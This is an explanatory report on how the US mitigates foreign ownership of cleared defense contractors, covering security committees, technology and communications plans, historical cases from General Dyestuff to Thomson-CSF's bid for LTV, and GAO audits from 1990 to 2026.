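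National interest determinations used to make an SSA less attractive to owners that wanted the most sensitive contracts. Section 842 removed that disadvantage for owners in the covered countries, so the British group would now gain little extra access by accepting a proxy agreement. DCSA can still reject an SSA and insist on a proxy agreement, but allied owners no longer have to choose a proxy agreement to avoid the need for a determination.

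## Security committees and day-to-day separation from the owner

The radar company's board might meet only four times a year, while its engineers could be in touch with the British group every day. Day-to-day separation therefore depends on a committee of the board, a security officer and written plans that DCSA approves.

### The government security committee

Every company under an SCA, SSA, proxy agreement or voting trust must have a government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, together with any officer directors who hold clearances, unless DCSA approves a different membership.

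The eCFR makes the committee responsible for internal rules that protect classified information and for ensuring that violations are promptly investigated and reported. Under the Department of Defense's procedures, the committee is also responsible for export controls and is expected to stop the company from doing anything "deemed adverse to performance on classified contracts". Its job therefore includes some protection against the owner steering the company, as well as against leaks.

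According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, the committee meets quarterly, as the board does. Between meetings, the facility security officer runs the system and is the committee's principal adviser. Management selects this officer, but the committee's chair must approve the appointment and any replacement, so a chief executive could not replace a strict officer with a more lenient one on their own. The committee also appoints a technology control officer as part of its export-control duties.

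The eCFR requires the committee to report a violation to DCSA once someone has determined that one occurred. DCSA's guidance on roles also requires directors and the security officer to report any known attempt to violate the agreement. If the British group asked for a restricted file and the company refused, the eCFR might not require a report, but DCSA's guidance would if the request broke the agreement.

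### The technology control plan

The technology control plan and the other plans are supplements to the main agreement, so DCSA and the company can change them without renegotiating the agreement. DCSA does not treat the mitigation as final until it has approved the required supplements.

The technology control plan is meant to keep foreign employees and visitors from seeing things at the company's site that they are not authorized to see. It can require distinctive badges, escorts, separate work areas and security briefings. Foreign citizens may receive only the information that the US government has cleared for them, for example through an export license. A British engineer on loan to the radar company might need an escort anywhere outside one work area.

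The eCFR describes this plan in terms of people who are not US citizens. That wording would not cover an American who works for the British group and could pass information to it just as easily. DCSA guidance that was online in December 2020 covers such a person by also restricting "affiliates", meaning the owner and its other businesses.

### The electronic communications plan

The owner could use a shared network to read the company's files, and daily emails to give its managers orders. The electronic communications plan addresses both risks. It includes a diagram showing which networks the two businesses will share and which the owner cannot reach. It also covers firewalls, monitoring, maintenance, remote administration and, where appropriate, separate email servers.

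Remote administration is a particular concern because a person who administers a server can often open whatever is on it. If the British group's IT department maintained the radar company's computers, its technicians might see far more than an inside director would.

The plan covers telephone and video calls as well as email. The committee sets the procedures, and employees must be briefed on their responsibilities. DCSA's revised template includes a log of changes to the plan and specifies which changes DCSA must approve in advance. If an outside contractor runs the network, the company must explain how it will prevent export violations by that contractor.

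DCSA's 2020 guidance gave a company 45 days after signing the mitigation agreement to submit this plan. A company could operate for weeks under a signed agreement without approved rules for its email, unless DCSA imposed interim measures. The agency had also dropped an earlier requirement for phone logs, which presumably saved clerical work but removed a record that inspectors could have examined.

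### The affiliated operations plan

Companies with the same owner often share payroll systems, insurance, lawyers and staff to save money. *Navigating the Affiliated Operations Plan*, a guide the Defense Security Service (now DCSA) wrote for companies in 2016, treats even cheap payroll software from the owner's group as a source of leverage over the company.

DSS defined affiliated operations broadly, including services that the American company provides to the owner's other businesses, since information can leak that way too. The definition also covers an accountant who works part-time as an affiliate's treasurer, and the use of the same medical insurer as the owner, even if the two businesses never discuss it.

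The guide goes through the main business functions and suggests safeguards for each. Four of them show the range of risks:

| Shared function | What the owner might learn or influence | Suggested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and pay | Who holds a clearance and what they work on; whom the company hires | Remove those details from shared data; leave all personnel decisions to the company |
| Finance | Clues to classified programs; the company's cash and long-term budgets | Have the committee approve the format of reports; mask sites, staff and customers; let the board pay operating costs without the owner's help |
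| Internal audit | Classified projects; working methods on classified contracts | Let the owner advise on the audit's scope, but use the company's own auditors or an outside firm |
| Sales, research and supply | Choice of products and suppliers; weaknesses in equipment for the government | Test the owner's products before delivery; tell the government customer about any used on classified contracts |

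The company must describe each service to DCSA, including who provides it, who pays, what software it uses and what information changes hands. Both the committee and DCSA generally have to approve a service before it starts. If DCSA discovers an unapproved service, it may lower the company's security rating. Companies can keep older approved service agreements until they make a substantive change.

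These safeguards are better at limiting what the owner learns than at reducing the company's dependence on the owner. The radar company can delete names from a payroll report, but it would still need a replacement if the British group withdrew the payroll system. DSS suggested that companies reserve the right to buy financial services elsewhere, which helps only if they can afford to switch.

### Buildings and visits

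DCSA generally does not let a cleared company share a location with its foreign owner or the owner's other businesses. DCSA decides what counts as sharing a location, and it may count separate offices on one campus or in adjoining buildings. A company must get DCSA's approval for a facilities location plan before moving close to an affiliate.

DSS's *Facilities Location Plan Template* (2012) asked companies to identify shared parking lots, cafeterias, dining areas and gyms, as well as physical barriers and access controls. Engineers who eat lunch together can discuss their work without sending an email or requesting a visit. The template also asked how the location would affect the company's other plans.

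Formal visits between the company and the owner's businesses need advance approval. Many SSAs and proxy agreements require seven days' notice to an outside director or proxy holder, except in an unforeseen emergency. By December 2020, DCSA was letting the committee set a different notice period if it informed the agency in writing. The committee also decides what counts as an emergency, and can review and approve an emergency visit afterward.

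Some visits can count as routine business under an SSA, but none can under a proxy agreement or voting trust, according to DCSA's comparison of the agreements. A British sales manager who could visit the radar company routinely under an SSA could therefore not do so under a proxy agreement.

### The annual report and meeting

The committee's chair sends DCSA a compliance report every year, starting one year after the agreement takes effect. It must describe any changes to security procedures and how the company is carrying out the agreement. It must also describe every act of noncompliance, accidental or deliberate, and what the company did to prevent a repeat. The chair also reports changes among senior managers and directors, with the reasons, and any reorganization, merger or sale.

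DCSA also meets the committee at least once a year to review compliance with the security arrangements, discuss practical problems and consider whether any controls need adjusting. The security officer takes part. The owner also attends under the standard proxy agreement, so a proxy holder with a complaint about the owner might prefer to raise it with DCSA privately.

DCSA officials must review each report, resolve or refer any problems in it, and keep it for 15 years with a record of their actions. The agency should therefore have a long record of the violations that companies admit to. The rules do not require it to publish the reports, and outsiders cannot use them to judge how well the system works.

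### An engineer asks for a call and a file

An engineer at the British group wants a video call with the radar company's antenna team and a shared copy of the design file for the antenna's protective cover. The radar company operates under an SSA. The regulations do not prescribe a single route for such a request, so the details would depend on the company's own plans, but it would probably go like this:

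1. The antenna team sends the request to the security officer, who asks whether it concerns a single conversation or a joint project. DSS's *FOCI Action Plan* included joint research among the arrangements that a company must declare. A joint project would need an affiliated operations plan, with approval from the committee and DCSA before work starts.
2. The technology control officer examines the file. If it is classified or export-controlled, the committee cannot release it on its own authority, and the company needs permission from the US government that covers this recipient. If it is neither, the company can use its own release procedures.
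3. The person named in the communications plan approves the call. If the engineer wants to come in person instead, the request goes through the visit rules, and probably to an outside director.
4. The company puts a copy of the file on a network that the plan lists as shared. It does not give the engineer an account on its internal design system. If it wants to use a new file-sharing service, it may have to revise the communications plan, record the change in the log and wait for DCSA's approval. Using the British group's software would probably also require an affiliated operations plan.
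5. The security officer keeps the approvals and any government authorization, so that the committee can account for the exchange in its annual report.

The company's plan determines what it logs about the call itself. A useful record would list the participants, the purpose, the approver and the exact version of the file. An inspector would still not know what people said unless someone had recorded the call or taken careful notes.

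The process could fail at the first step if the antenna team described a continuing project as a single call, and DCSA might then never hear about it. The technology control officer could also misjudge the file. The best thickness for an antenna cover depends partly on the radar's frequency, so an ordinary-looking drawing could reveal something about performance. A technician might also set the wrong permissions and expose the whole folder.

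On the call, the British engineer might ask about the next version of the antenna, and an American colleague might answer. The engineer might also mention that the group will pay for it only if it uses the group's own components. No secret would have leaked and every approval would be in order, but the owner would have started to steer the design. The communications plan is supposed to prevent influence that could harm classified contracts, but someone on the call would have to recognize the remark as influence and report it.

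### What DCSA can check for itself

DCSA can check the physical and technical controls most easily. Its inspectors can walk through the building with the facilities plan, see whether visitors wear the right badges, and compare the network's settings with the approved diagram. They can also look for missing approvals, or for invoices from the owner that match no approved service. But an inspection shows only what is in place at the time, and a company could reconnect a firewall before the inspectors arrived.

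DCSA depends much more on honest reporting to monitor conversations and influence. It cannot reconstruct an unrecorded phone call, and it would struggle to show that an "emergency" visit was routine. The annual report has the same weakness, because officials can test what the chair wrote but may have no reason to look for an incident the chair left out.

The chair might leave it out unknowingly, because outside directors are part-time and hear about most contacts with the owner from the company's staff. Those staff may hesitate to report a colleague or a request from the group that ultimately owns their employer. If the antenna team doesn't report the remark on components, the security officer, the committee and DCSA may all believe that the call went as approved.

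## The historical record, from wartime seizures to the LTV missile sale

At first, the United States seized important foreign-owned companies rather than bargaining with their owners. Six months after the country entered the First World War, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which banned business with the enemy and let the government seize enemy-owned property. President Woodrow Wilson put A. Mitchell Palmer, a former congressman, in charge of the seizures as Alien Property Custodian. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026), Palmer went first to Bayer, the German maker of aspirin. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a new Custodian's office in March 1942.

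*The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) traces today's mitigation agreements to the wartime seizures. Verstein, a law professor who drew on archives, records requests and interviews, puts the property taken at about half a billion dollars in each war. German chemical manufacturing made up a third of the net value taken in the second war.

### The trouble with replacing the managers

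Seizure removed a foreign owner more completely than any voting trust, because the owner lost the profits as well as the votes. The Custodian then had to find people to run the factories. The existing managers knew the chemistry and the customers, but the German owners had chosen them, and some might still be loyal to Germany. Few Americans without German connections knew the business. During the Second World War, the Custodian told Congress that skilled people were hard to find.

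The power to fill these jobs also invited favoritism. Palmer made fellow members of the Democratic Committee counsel to a textile company and vice-president of a shipping line, according to Verstein. The third Custodian went to jail for taking bribes to sell seized companies back to their German owners. During the Second World War, a businessman joined the boards of two of his seized competitors soon after hiring the serving Custodian to run a utility company. Time's *Strange Doings at Aniline* reported that a friend and neighbor of Roosevelt's became president of General Aniline & Film, a large chemical and camera company, at $90,000 a year.

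Modern agreements leave an official fewer jobs to hand out, because the owner makes the first nominations and DCSA only approves them.

Verstein also cites evidence that many seized chemical companies grew more slowly than private ones. Poor managers may be part of the reason, but the seized companies had also lost their German parents' research and supplies, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

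Seizure was also hard to undo. General Aniline was the largest of the 434 enemy companies that the government seized in the Second World War, according to Time, and the government did not sell it until 1965.

### Ernst Halbach and General Dyestuff

General Dyestuff, a New York company, sold dyes for I.G. Farben, the German chemical cartel, and for General Aniline. General Dyestuff's president, Ernst Halbach (Ernest in court records), was an American by birth. The Custodian seized all of the company's shares in June 1942.

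In Verstein's account, the Custodian decided that Halbach "had been a cloak for the enemy" and removed 80 percent of the board, including him. Louis Johnson, a well-connected lawyer and future secretary of defense, replaced Halbach but was no expert on dyes. The company soon got into difficulty, and the Custodian brought Halbach back as a "special consultant". Before long Halbach was running the company again and earning more than Johnson. When Congress asked three years later why Halbach was still there, Johnson replied that his leaving would harm the war effort.

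The U.S. Court of Claims described these events differently in *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971), a suit by the company's former shareholders and their heirs. It found that the government had dismissed none of General Dyestuff's key employees, and that Halbach ran the company throughout the war and for several years afterward. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because the court also mentioned a "titular president" who served while Halbach acted as chief executive. Halbach could have lost his title and his seat on the board but kept most of his authority, or regained it quickly.

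The larger disagreement is over whether Halbach was an enemy agent. Verstein calls him one. A 1942 Treasury report concluded that Farben still controlled General Dyestuff, but the Custodian's own investigators later cleared Halbach. In December 1943, a lawyer the Custodian had appointed advised that the seizure "was not valid legally". The Court of Claims agreed that Halbach was loyal and awarded the shareholders about $21.3 million.

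The court inferred that officials trusted Halbach because the government kept him but dismissed everyone at General Aniline with past Farben connections. Officials may instead have distrusted him but had nobody else who could do the job. The case is good evidence that expertise can make a manager almost impossible to replace, but much weaker evidence that the government knowingly left an enemy agent in charge.

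### How Farben gave up its legal ties

The court records also show how hard it can be to tell whether an owner has given up control. From 1926, General Dyestuff's shareholders, including Halbach, gave Farben options to buy their shares for $100 each plus interest. Farben later transferred the options to American companies under its influence. Farben's New York lawyers held the share certificates, so it could take control at any time.

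In the summer of 1939, as war approached, Farben changed its strategy. The American company that held the options canceled them without payment, giving up the right to pay $600,000 for shares with a book value of more than $2.85 million. The largest shareholder, a brother of Farben's chief executive, sold his shares back to General Dyestuff, and Halbach bought enough of them to gain a majority. Farben told the German economics ministry that it intended to abolish "all legal ties" to the shareholders of its foreign sales companies and rely on trusted friends instead.

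The court's majority concluded that Halbach had become a truly independent owner. He had hired a man Farben had dismissed for being Jewish, and later made him export manager. He had bargained Farben down by 5 percent on a large dye purchase in 1940. The company's profits went to its American shareholders, and Farben had no way to make Halbach give the company back.

Judge Skelton dissented. He thought that no competent business would give away such a valuable option without a secret promise that it would get the company back after the war. He also pointed to a precedent that Farben had cited to the German ministry. During the First World War, the Custodian had seized the dye company shares held by Herman Metz, an American who represented the German manufacturer Hoechst. Metz recovered the shares in court after the war and then put them back at Hoechst's disposal, apparently out of goodwill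 alone.

The judges had far more evidence than DCSA could expect to gather on a foreign buyer. Their evidence included captured German files, testimony from Farben officials, more than 900 exhibits and over 2,800 pages of oral testimony. Even so, the court official who had heard the witnesses admitted he had no deep conviction that his findings for the shareholders were right.

A modern foreign-interest certificate would have revealed the options, and probably General Dyestuff's reliance on Farben for imported dyes, but not whether Halbach felt he owed Farben the company. A proxy agreement has the same gap, since a manager may still feel grateful to the owner or hope for a future job after the agreement removes the owner's votes.

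### From seizure to supervision

After the war, some officials wanted to rely less on taking ownership. In 1949 David Bazelon, who ran the Office of Alien Property and later became a federal judge, led secret discussions among several departments. A memorandum from that February, which Verstein found, proposed much greater use of supervisors appointed by the agency in charge.

Supervision had been used before. One of the Office of Alien Property Custodian's reports listed property under supervision separately from property it had seized. During the war the Custodian also placed representatives inside companies vital to the war effort to inspect them and report back. His appointees to company boards could consult his office about policy. These roles resemble those of outside directors and security officers today. But the 1949 discussions concerned how the government should control foreign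 assets, and Verstein does not cite a document showing that the people who later designed mitigation agreements drew on them.

The Pentagon's industrial security rules of September 1955 are a clearer ancestor of the present system. A facility under foreign ownership, control or influence could not receive any security clearance. To decide whether that influence existed, officials considered factors such as a foreigner's power over appointing directors and managers, and the use of trusts and proxies in the company's structure.

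The rules did not mention agreements that could fix the problem. Verstein thinks companies could see from the criteria what to change, because a contractor that took away its foreign shareholder's power over appointments would have a better case for a clearance. This is plausible, but Verstein infers it from the text of the rules, not from records of what companies did. Outsiders would also have struggled to follow the policy, because within a year the government had removed the rules from the published code without rescinding them.

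The 1955 rules aimed to prevent unauthorized disclosure, sabotage, and "any other act detrimental to the security of the United States". Officials therefore worried about what a foreign owner might do to the work, as well as about leaks, long before the present definition of FOCI.

Verstein argues that the system also had a training purpose. If trusted Americans gained experience inside foreign-owned companies in peacetime, they could take over in a war, and the government would not need another Halbach. The present agreements only partly support this argument. An outside director who attends quarterly meetings would learn something about the radar company, but probably not enough to run its factory. The cleared American executives who manage it every day would be much better prepared.

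For years the Pentagon settled terms with each company separately. When GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined foreign-owned contractors in the mid-1990s, one still had a unique "memorandum of agreement" instead of a standard instrument.

The department introduced the SSA in 1984. Until then, a foreign company that bought a whole American contractor generally had to keep its representatives off the board for the contractor to keep its clearance. The SSA allowed them on the board, which made American defense companies more attractive to foreign buyers that wanted a working business and not just dividends. By 1990 the House Armed Services Committee was asking GAO about the new agreements.

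### Thomson-CSF bids for LTV's missiles

The best-known dispute over an SSA began in a bankruptcy court. LTV, a steel and defense company in Dallas, had been in bankruptcy since 1986 and wanted to sell its aircraft and missile businesses to help pay its debts. The two businesses together earned $131 million on sales of $1.7 billion in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed and Marietta Sign Deal on LTV Assets* (1992). In February 1992 the American companies Lockheed and Martin Marietta agreed to buy them for $355 million.

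Thomson-CSF, a French defense electronics company, had already bid $230 million for LTV's missile business, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, and it raised its offer to $280 million and then $300 million. The Carlyle Group, a Washington investment firm, offered another $150 million for the aircraft business. The bankruptcy court approved their joint offer of $450 million in April.

The French state owned Thomson, which owned 60 percent of Thomson-CSF. The Congressional Research Service (1992) described two ways to handle this foreign ownership. An all-American board could run the missile business while Thomson-CSF held only a financial stake, as under a proxy agreement. Alternatively, under a special security agreement (SSA), which Thomson-CSF preferred, it could have voting seats on the board and some access to technology.

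Thomson-CSF planned a board with a special committee of American directors to review defense technology and exports, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The committee's provisional members were a retired Army general, a former chairman of the American defense company Hughes Aircraft, and the former head of LTV's aerospace business. Thomson-CSF would have two of the other board seats, Hughes would have one, and the missile division's managers would fill the rest.

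The appointment of the former LTV executive would break today's rule against prior ties. The former Hughes chairman might also have been a problem, since Hughes planned to buy 15 percent of the missile business. The managers could have held the deciding votes on ordinary business, much as the officer directors do on the radar company's board of seven.

A financial stake without board seats had little appeal for Thomson-CSF. When the company later considered a holding of up to 10 percent, a stock analyst told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the stake would not give Thomson-CSF access to the technology that had attracted it to LTV. The same objection would apply to most of what a proxy agreement offers. An owner may have honest reasons for wanting more, such as planning products together or sharing unclassified methods, but Thomson-CSF's interest in the technology was also what worried its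 opponents.

They had some reason to doubt that Thomson-CSF could keep a customer's secrets from a determined government. The company had built Iraq's air defenses, and around the time of the 1991 Gulf War American agents persuaded it to hand over sensitive information about them, according to a history that Verstein cites. The French government, which controlled the company, presumably could have obtained a customer's secrets too.

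In testimony summarized in *Defense Industrial Security* (1992), GAO said it could not determine how much influence the French government had over Thomson-CSF. The company might have operated purely as a business, but the government had legal power over its strategic goals and direction. American officials therefore had to decide how much that power mattered without knowing how often France used it.

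The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service, seems to have been more certain. Representative Larry Hopkins, who had read the agency's classified assessment, said it rated the deal riskier than any of the 200 others the agency had examined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LTV Unit Sale Unacceptable, Pentagon Says*. But Hopkins could not explain the reasoning, and the public had no way to check it. Lockheed and Martin Marietta, the losing bidders, led the opposition to the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Their commercial motive is a reason to be careful with claims that reached the press through opponents of the deal, though it did not make the security concerns wrong.

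### The collapse and the second sale

In early July, CFIUS voted to recommend that President George H. W. Bush reject the bid, according to Time's *C'est Non!*. Thomson-CSF withdrew its offer from the review before the president had to decide. It then considered Northrop, Raytheon and Loral as possible American partners, but never bought the business.

Carlyle, Northrop and Loral won the two divisions instead, with a bid that included $440 million in cash. The cash alone was $10 million less than the offer that had collapsed, and $85 million more than Lockheed and Martin Marietta had first agreed to pay. Excluding Thomson-CSF therefore delayed the sale but seems to have lost LTV's creditors little money. The combined figure doesn't show how much was for the missile division, so the creditors could have lost more on that part of the sale.

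LTV was fortunate that American buyers wanted the business. If Lockheed and Martin Marietta had been the only alternative, and had not raised their first offer, the price would have been $95 million below the joint French and American bid. Carlyle sued Martin Marietta, alleging that it had interfered with the earlier deal, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

No SSA ever took effect at LTV, though the affair is sometimes treated as a failure of the SSA. American officials did not trust one to protect missile secrets from an owner controlled by a foreign government. They may have been right, but nobody can know whether the American directors would have stopped a leak or a damaging change in strategy.

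### What Congress and the White House changed

Congress responded in October 1992 by barring companies that foreign governments control from certain classified contracts. The law was first numbered 10 U.S.C. 2536 and is now 10 U.S.C. 4874. Because the Pentagon requires a waiver only under an SSA, in practice it favors the proxy agreement that Thomson-CSF had not wanted.

Congress also changed the Exon-Florio law of 1988, which lets the president block foreign acquisitions that threaten national security. The new version required CFIUS to give closer scrutiny to buyers controlled by foreign governments. FindLaw's *Issues in Acquisitions of Defense Industry Contractors* attributes the change directly to the Thomson-CSF bid.

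Both changes depended on who controlled the buyer, not on how well existing agreements had worked. The new bar would not have applied to a private French company with the same plans for the missiles, even if it was just as willing to help its government. But state control is easier to establish than loyalty, as the General Dyestuff case had shown, and Congress may have preferred a rule that officials could apply without guessing at a company's motives.

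Bush signed the order creating the National Industrial Security Program in January 1993, two weeks before leaving office. According to GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), many provisions on voting trusts, proxy agreements and SSAs in the program's new manual were similar to those in the Pentagon's older regulation.

Foreign purchases continued despite the Thomson-CSF affair. By 1996, GAO counted 54 companies under the three strictest instruments. Britain's Rolls-Royce bought the American engine maker Allison in 1995, and Verstein lists Rolls-Royce's American operations among those later covered by an agreement. The purchase shows that a foreign owner could accept limits and complete a deal, but not whether the limits worked.

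The public history probably gives too much weight to disputes. The Thomson-CSF bid produced hearings and newspaper stories, while a company that followed its agreement for ten years, or one whose owner secretly got around it, might leave almost no public record. GAO's inspections offer better evidence because its auditors examined companies with agreements already in force, although its 1996 report is only the unclassified version of one it sent to Congress in 1995.

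## Government audits of the system, 1990 to 2026

Congress's auditors can read the Pentagon's files on foreign-owned contractors, visit the companies and question the inspectors. Five of the auditors' reports between 1990 and 2026 cover mitigation agreements. The first three deal mainly with foreign ownership, while the last two deal with all cleared contractors. Most cleared contractors have no mitigation agreement, so the figures in the last two reports are weaker evidence about the agreements.

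### Doubts about the first SSAs

In March 1990 GAO told the House Armed Services Committee how much classified work companies did under SSAs and what security officials thought of the agreements. Its staff had interviewed current and former officials and analyzed about half of the 20 SSAs in force in November 1989.

Ten of the 20 companies had British owners. Together the 20 held about 325 classified contracts and subcontracts worth almost $1.3 billion, including work on the stealth bomber. Pentagon policy normally limited them to information classified secret or lower, but three had permission to see top secret information.

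The officials knew of no leak under an SSA but disagreed about how safe the agreements were. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought an SSA protected secrets as well as a proxy agreement did. Security officials in the military services and the Defense Investigative Service, DSS's forerunner, generally thought the policy was too weak for such sensitive work. A 1989 Army memorandum described foreign influence under an SSA as "not negated, but rather accepted as a risk/hazard".

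The files partly supported the critics. Several commands asked to keep almost every contract with one company without explaining why they needed each one. In another case, a service requested and received an SSA even though its own files showed that several American firms could do the work. Interim measures for newly bought companies were supposed to last 120 days but sometimes lasted a year or more. The companies could win new contracts in the meantime, which weakened the government's negotiating position. Several outside directors had previously dealt with the companies they were supposed to oversee.

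The military services could also weaken one another's negotiating positions. The Air Force sponsored one contractor for ten years of top secret work under an SSA. Army and Navy officials said this made it harder for them to insist on a proxy agreement. They eventually accepted the SSA, but on their own contracts they limited the company to secret information for up to five years.

Pentagon officials replied that one military service's sponsorship of a company did not oblige the others to give it work. They also said they had strengthened the agreements since 1984, for example by requiring the owner to give notice before removing a director.

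Like the Pentagon, the Department of Energy had weak controls. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1991) concluded that the department needed better ways to identify contractors with foreign interests.

### Directors who rarely checked

The 1996 report gives the closest view of how the agreements worked inside companies. GAO examined 13 of the 54 companies then under voting trusts, proxy agreements or SSAs, along with the company that had its own "memorandum of agreement". It assessed whether the agreements, as written and as carried out, protected secrets and kept foreign owners from harming classified contracts. It found some risk of foreign control or unauthorized access at most of the 14 companies, but did not determine whether anyone had obtained secrets.

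Most of the government-approved directors, proxy holders and trustees did little checking. They thought their job was to make sure the company had security policies and to attend four meetings a year. They left oversight of visits almost entirely to the company's security officer, who generally knew little about its business or its defense programs. At a few companies, they also interviewed some of the engineers who had met the parent's staff, asked whether exclusive deals with the parent were hurting the company, and came in more than once a quarter.

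At several companies, the auditors found hundreds of visits by the foreign owner's staff, as well as long stays, often by engineers and other technical employees. The company's employees were supposed to report what they had discussed with the visitors. Almost all of the reports listed only the people present and the name of the program, so directors could not tell from them whether the company's engineers had disclosed information they shouldn't have.

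At four companies, some of the approved Americans appeared to have conflicts of interest. Two companies under proxy agreements had a proxy holder who was also the chief executive. These men earned up to $50,000 a year for protecting the Pentagon's interests and more than $100,000 for running the foreign-owned business. The current rule against prior ties seems to bar a company from nominating its serving chief executive as a proxy holder.

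The limits on what SSA companies could see were also looser in practice than in the written rules. At least 12 of the 33 companies (36 percent) had exceptions, covering at least 47 contracts, that gave them access to top secret or similarly restricted information.

The Pentagon agreed with most of the report but disputed the finding that most directors did little. It said the visits were legal and it was already educating directors and encouraging them to do more. GAO replied that it and the Pentagon had both seen that encouragement rejected, and that the department should make the improvements mandatory. A 1993 survey by the government's security and intelligence agencies supports the auditors. It found that directors who set up their own checks were more successful than those who relied on the company's managers.

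### Late reports and missing records

In 2005 GAO examined whether DSS could be confident its oversight of companies under FOCI was good enough. GAO staff read the files on 27 contractors and visited eight of those contractors and nine of DSS's 25 field offices. They did not choose the files at random, so the findings show that certain failures happened but can't be used to estimate how common they were.

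Some companies told DSS about foreign connections very late, or not at all:

- One reported foreign influence 21 months after awarding a subcontract to a foreign entity.
- Another hired a foreign citizen as its president without telling DSS. The agency's local representative found out nine months later from the company's website.
- A foreign citizen sat on a third company's board for 15 months before DSS knew, and it learned of this only because the auditors discovered it.

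Two companies with new foreign owners also appeared to have worked without any agreement, one for at least six months and the other for two. Company officials said DSS had not suspended their clearances, although the manual at the time required suspension. Some field offices told the auditors they would suspend a company in that position, while others rarely did so if it was cooperating.

DSS headquarters could not say how many companies were under mitigation agreements. It tracked voting trusts, proxy agreements and SSAs, but field offices kept the records of lighter measures on paper. It did not combine the companies' annual compliance reports to look for trends, or use its own intelligence on foreign spying to test whether the agreements were working. Its inspectors had to trace ownership through complicated corporate structures, but many said they lacked the training to do it well.

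The Pentagon rejected seven of the eight recommendations and partly accepted the other. Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary, wrote that every cleared company had Americans with security clearances who were responsible for protecting its classified information. She argued that this information could be at risk, even from a foreign owner, only if they were to "break the law" by giving it to an unauthorized person.

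Haave's argument covers deliberate leaks but not careless ones. An employee who saves a classified file on the wrong server may expose it by accident. If the argument were right, mitigation agreements would also be almost unnecessary for protecting secrets, since every company with a clearance has cleared Americans in charge of its secrets. The argument also does not address owners who harm a classified contract without seeing any secrets.

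The department's stronger objection was that the auditors had not shown that more data would protect classified information, and the report identified no leak during the months of delay. But the department's claim that the delay had no direct bearing on leaks is harder to accept, because if a foreign-owned company is just as safe for six months without an agreement, it is unclear why it needs one afterward.

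### Better analysis but slower agreements

DSS had fixed some of these problems by the time GAO published *Protecting Classified Information* (2018). GAO examined how the agency had changed since 2005 and how it was preparing for a new method of inspection. It chose 13 facilities, including at least two with mitigation agreements in each of DSS's four regions. As in 2005, the sample was too small and selective to represent the whole program.

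DSS had set up a headquarters division in 2008 to analyze foreign influence, partly in response to the 2005 report. Its staff included specialists in business, intelligence and international law, and seven of the 13 case files contained a summary of their analysis. The division also sent inspectors a weekly digest of news about cleared companies, so DSS could learn of a foreign purchase even if the company failed to report it. DSS could also now count its cases, and in June 2017 about 630 of more than 12,000 cleared facilities had mitigation agreements.

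The average time to approve and implement a mitigation plan rose from 93 days in the department's 2015 report to Congress to 204 days in its 2017 report. Officials attributed the increase partly to more complex agreements and the need to coordinate with government customers. More careful analysis may have justified some of the extra time, but the auditors did not compare the quality of the older and newer plans.

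DSS also had too few people to do its inspections. It left about 60 percent of cleared facilities unreviewed in fiscal year 2016. An average field office had about eight industrial security representatives, the staff who inspect and advise companies, for about 470 facilities. Contractors sent DSS more than 46,000 reports of suspicious contacts that year, almost 18 percent more than the year before, while the staff who analyzed them grew by 7 percent.

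DSS planned to inspect companies according to the value of their technology and the threats to it, instead of using a standard checklist. GAO recommended that DSS first work out what each agency and company would do and what resources the new method needed, and DSS agreed.

### The 2026 audit: money, staff and inspections

For its April 2026 report, GAO examined the resources DCSA devotes to overseeing cleared contractors, how it manages risk, and its plans to replace its main database. GAO analyzed five years of agency data and interviewed officials and industry representatives. In April and May 2025, it also held 12 focus groups with 80 regional staff, 24 percent of the agency's regional workforce in this field. Inspectors, computer security and counterintelligence specialists, and managers met in separate groups.

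The data show how DCSA's resources and its output of security reviews changed:

| Fiscal year | Spending ($ millions) | Total staff | Field staff | Security reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 109.4 | 400 | 319 | 49 |
| 2022 | 103.7 | 412 | 310 | 2,775 |
| 2023 | 102.8 | 394 | 294 | 3,618 |
| 2024 | 139.0 | 403 | 293 | 4,692 |
| 2025 | 163.2 | 479 | 329 | 4,634 |

DCSA completed few reviews in 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic and used remote monitoring instead. In 2025 the agency had 76 more staff than the year before but completed slightly fewer reviews. Much of the growth was not for inspections. Headquarters operations gained 42 people, partly to vet companies for a wider range of contracts, and some of the extra money went toward replacing the database. The field gained 36 people, who may not have had time to increase the number of reviews much.

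In 2023, 9,611 cleared facilities were due for a review, and DCSA completed 3,618 reviews, or about 38 percent of the number required. In 2025, it reviewed at most about 37 percent of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities it oversees, but this comparison overstates the shortfall because many facilities are due for a review only every 18 months.

Foreign-owned companies probably get more attention than average. Facilities under mitigation agreements are due for a review every 12 months, even if they hold no classified material. DCSA's guidance for 2024 listed gaps of more than 18 months between reviews of facilities under FOCI as one of its main risks, which suggests that the agency gives these facilities priority but does not always meet the 12-month standard. The report does not give a separate inspection rate for them. The Mid-Atlantic region has about 45 percent of the facilities under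 FOCI, so a shortage of inspectors there would affect these companies most.

### What inspectors find and what they miss

DCSA handled 815 security violations during fiscal year 2025. A violation is a failure to follow the manual that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Contractors reported most of the violations, and most were data spills, in which classified information is found on an unclassified system. DCSA had closed 576 of the cases by September, after an average of about 67 days.

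It also had 1,032 open vulnerabilities, weaknesses that someone could exploit to reach classified information. The largest groups concerned security procedures and training. About 78 percent had been open for 90 days or less. These figures cover all cleared companies. GAO does not break them down by type of owner, so they cannot show whether companies under mitigation agreements have more violations than American-owned ones, or whether any of the spills reached a foreign owner.

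Officials told the auditors that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. If that is right, the facilities DCSA has not visited probably have many problems it does not know about. But the delay may not cause all of the increase, because the facilities that wait longest may also differ in other ways, such as having less experienced security staff.

In eight of the 12 groups, inspectors said on-site reviews were critical for finding violations. In six groups, inspectors complained that companies' self-inspections were inadequate, and some said companies had "pencil whipped" the forms, filling them in without checking. In six groups, inspectors also said that many companies' programs for detecting disloyal or careless employees were ineffective. One recalled asking a five-person company about its program and being told that employees "look at each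 other". The auditors counted a group if even one participant raised the point, so these numbers do not measure how many inspectors agreed.

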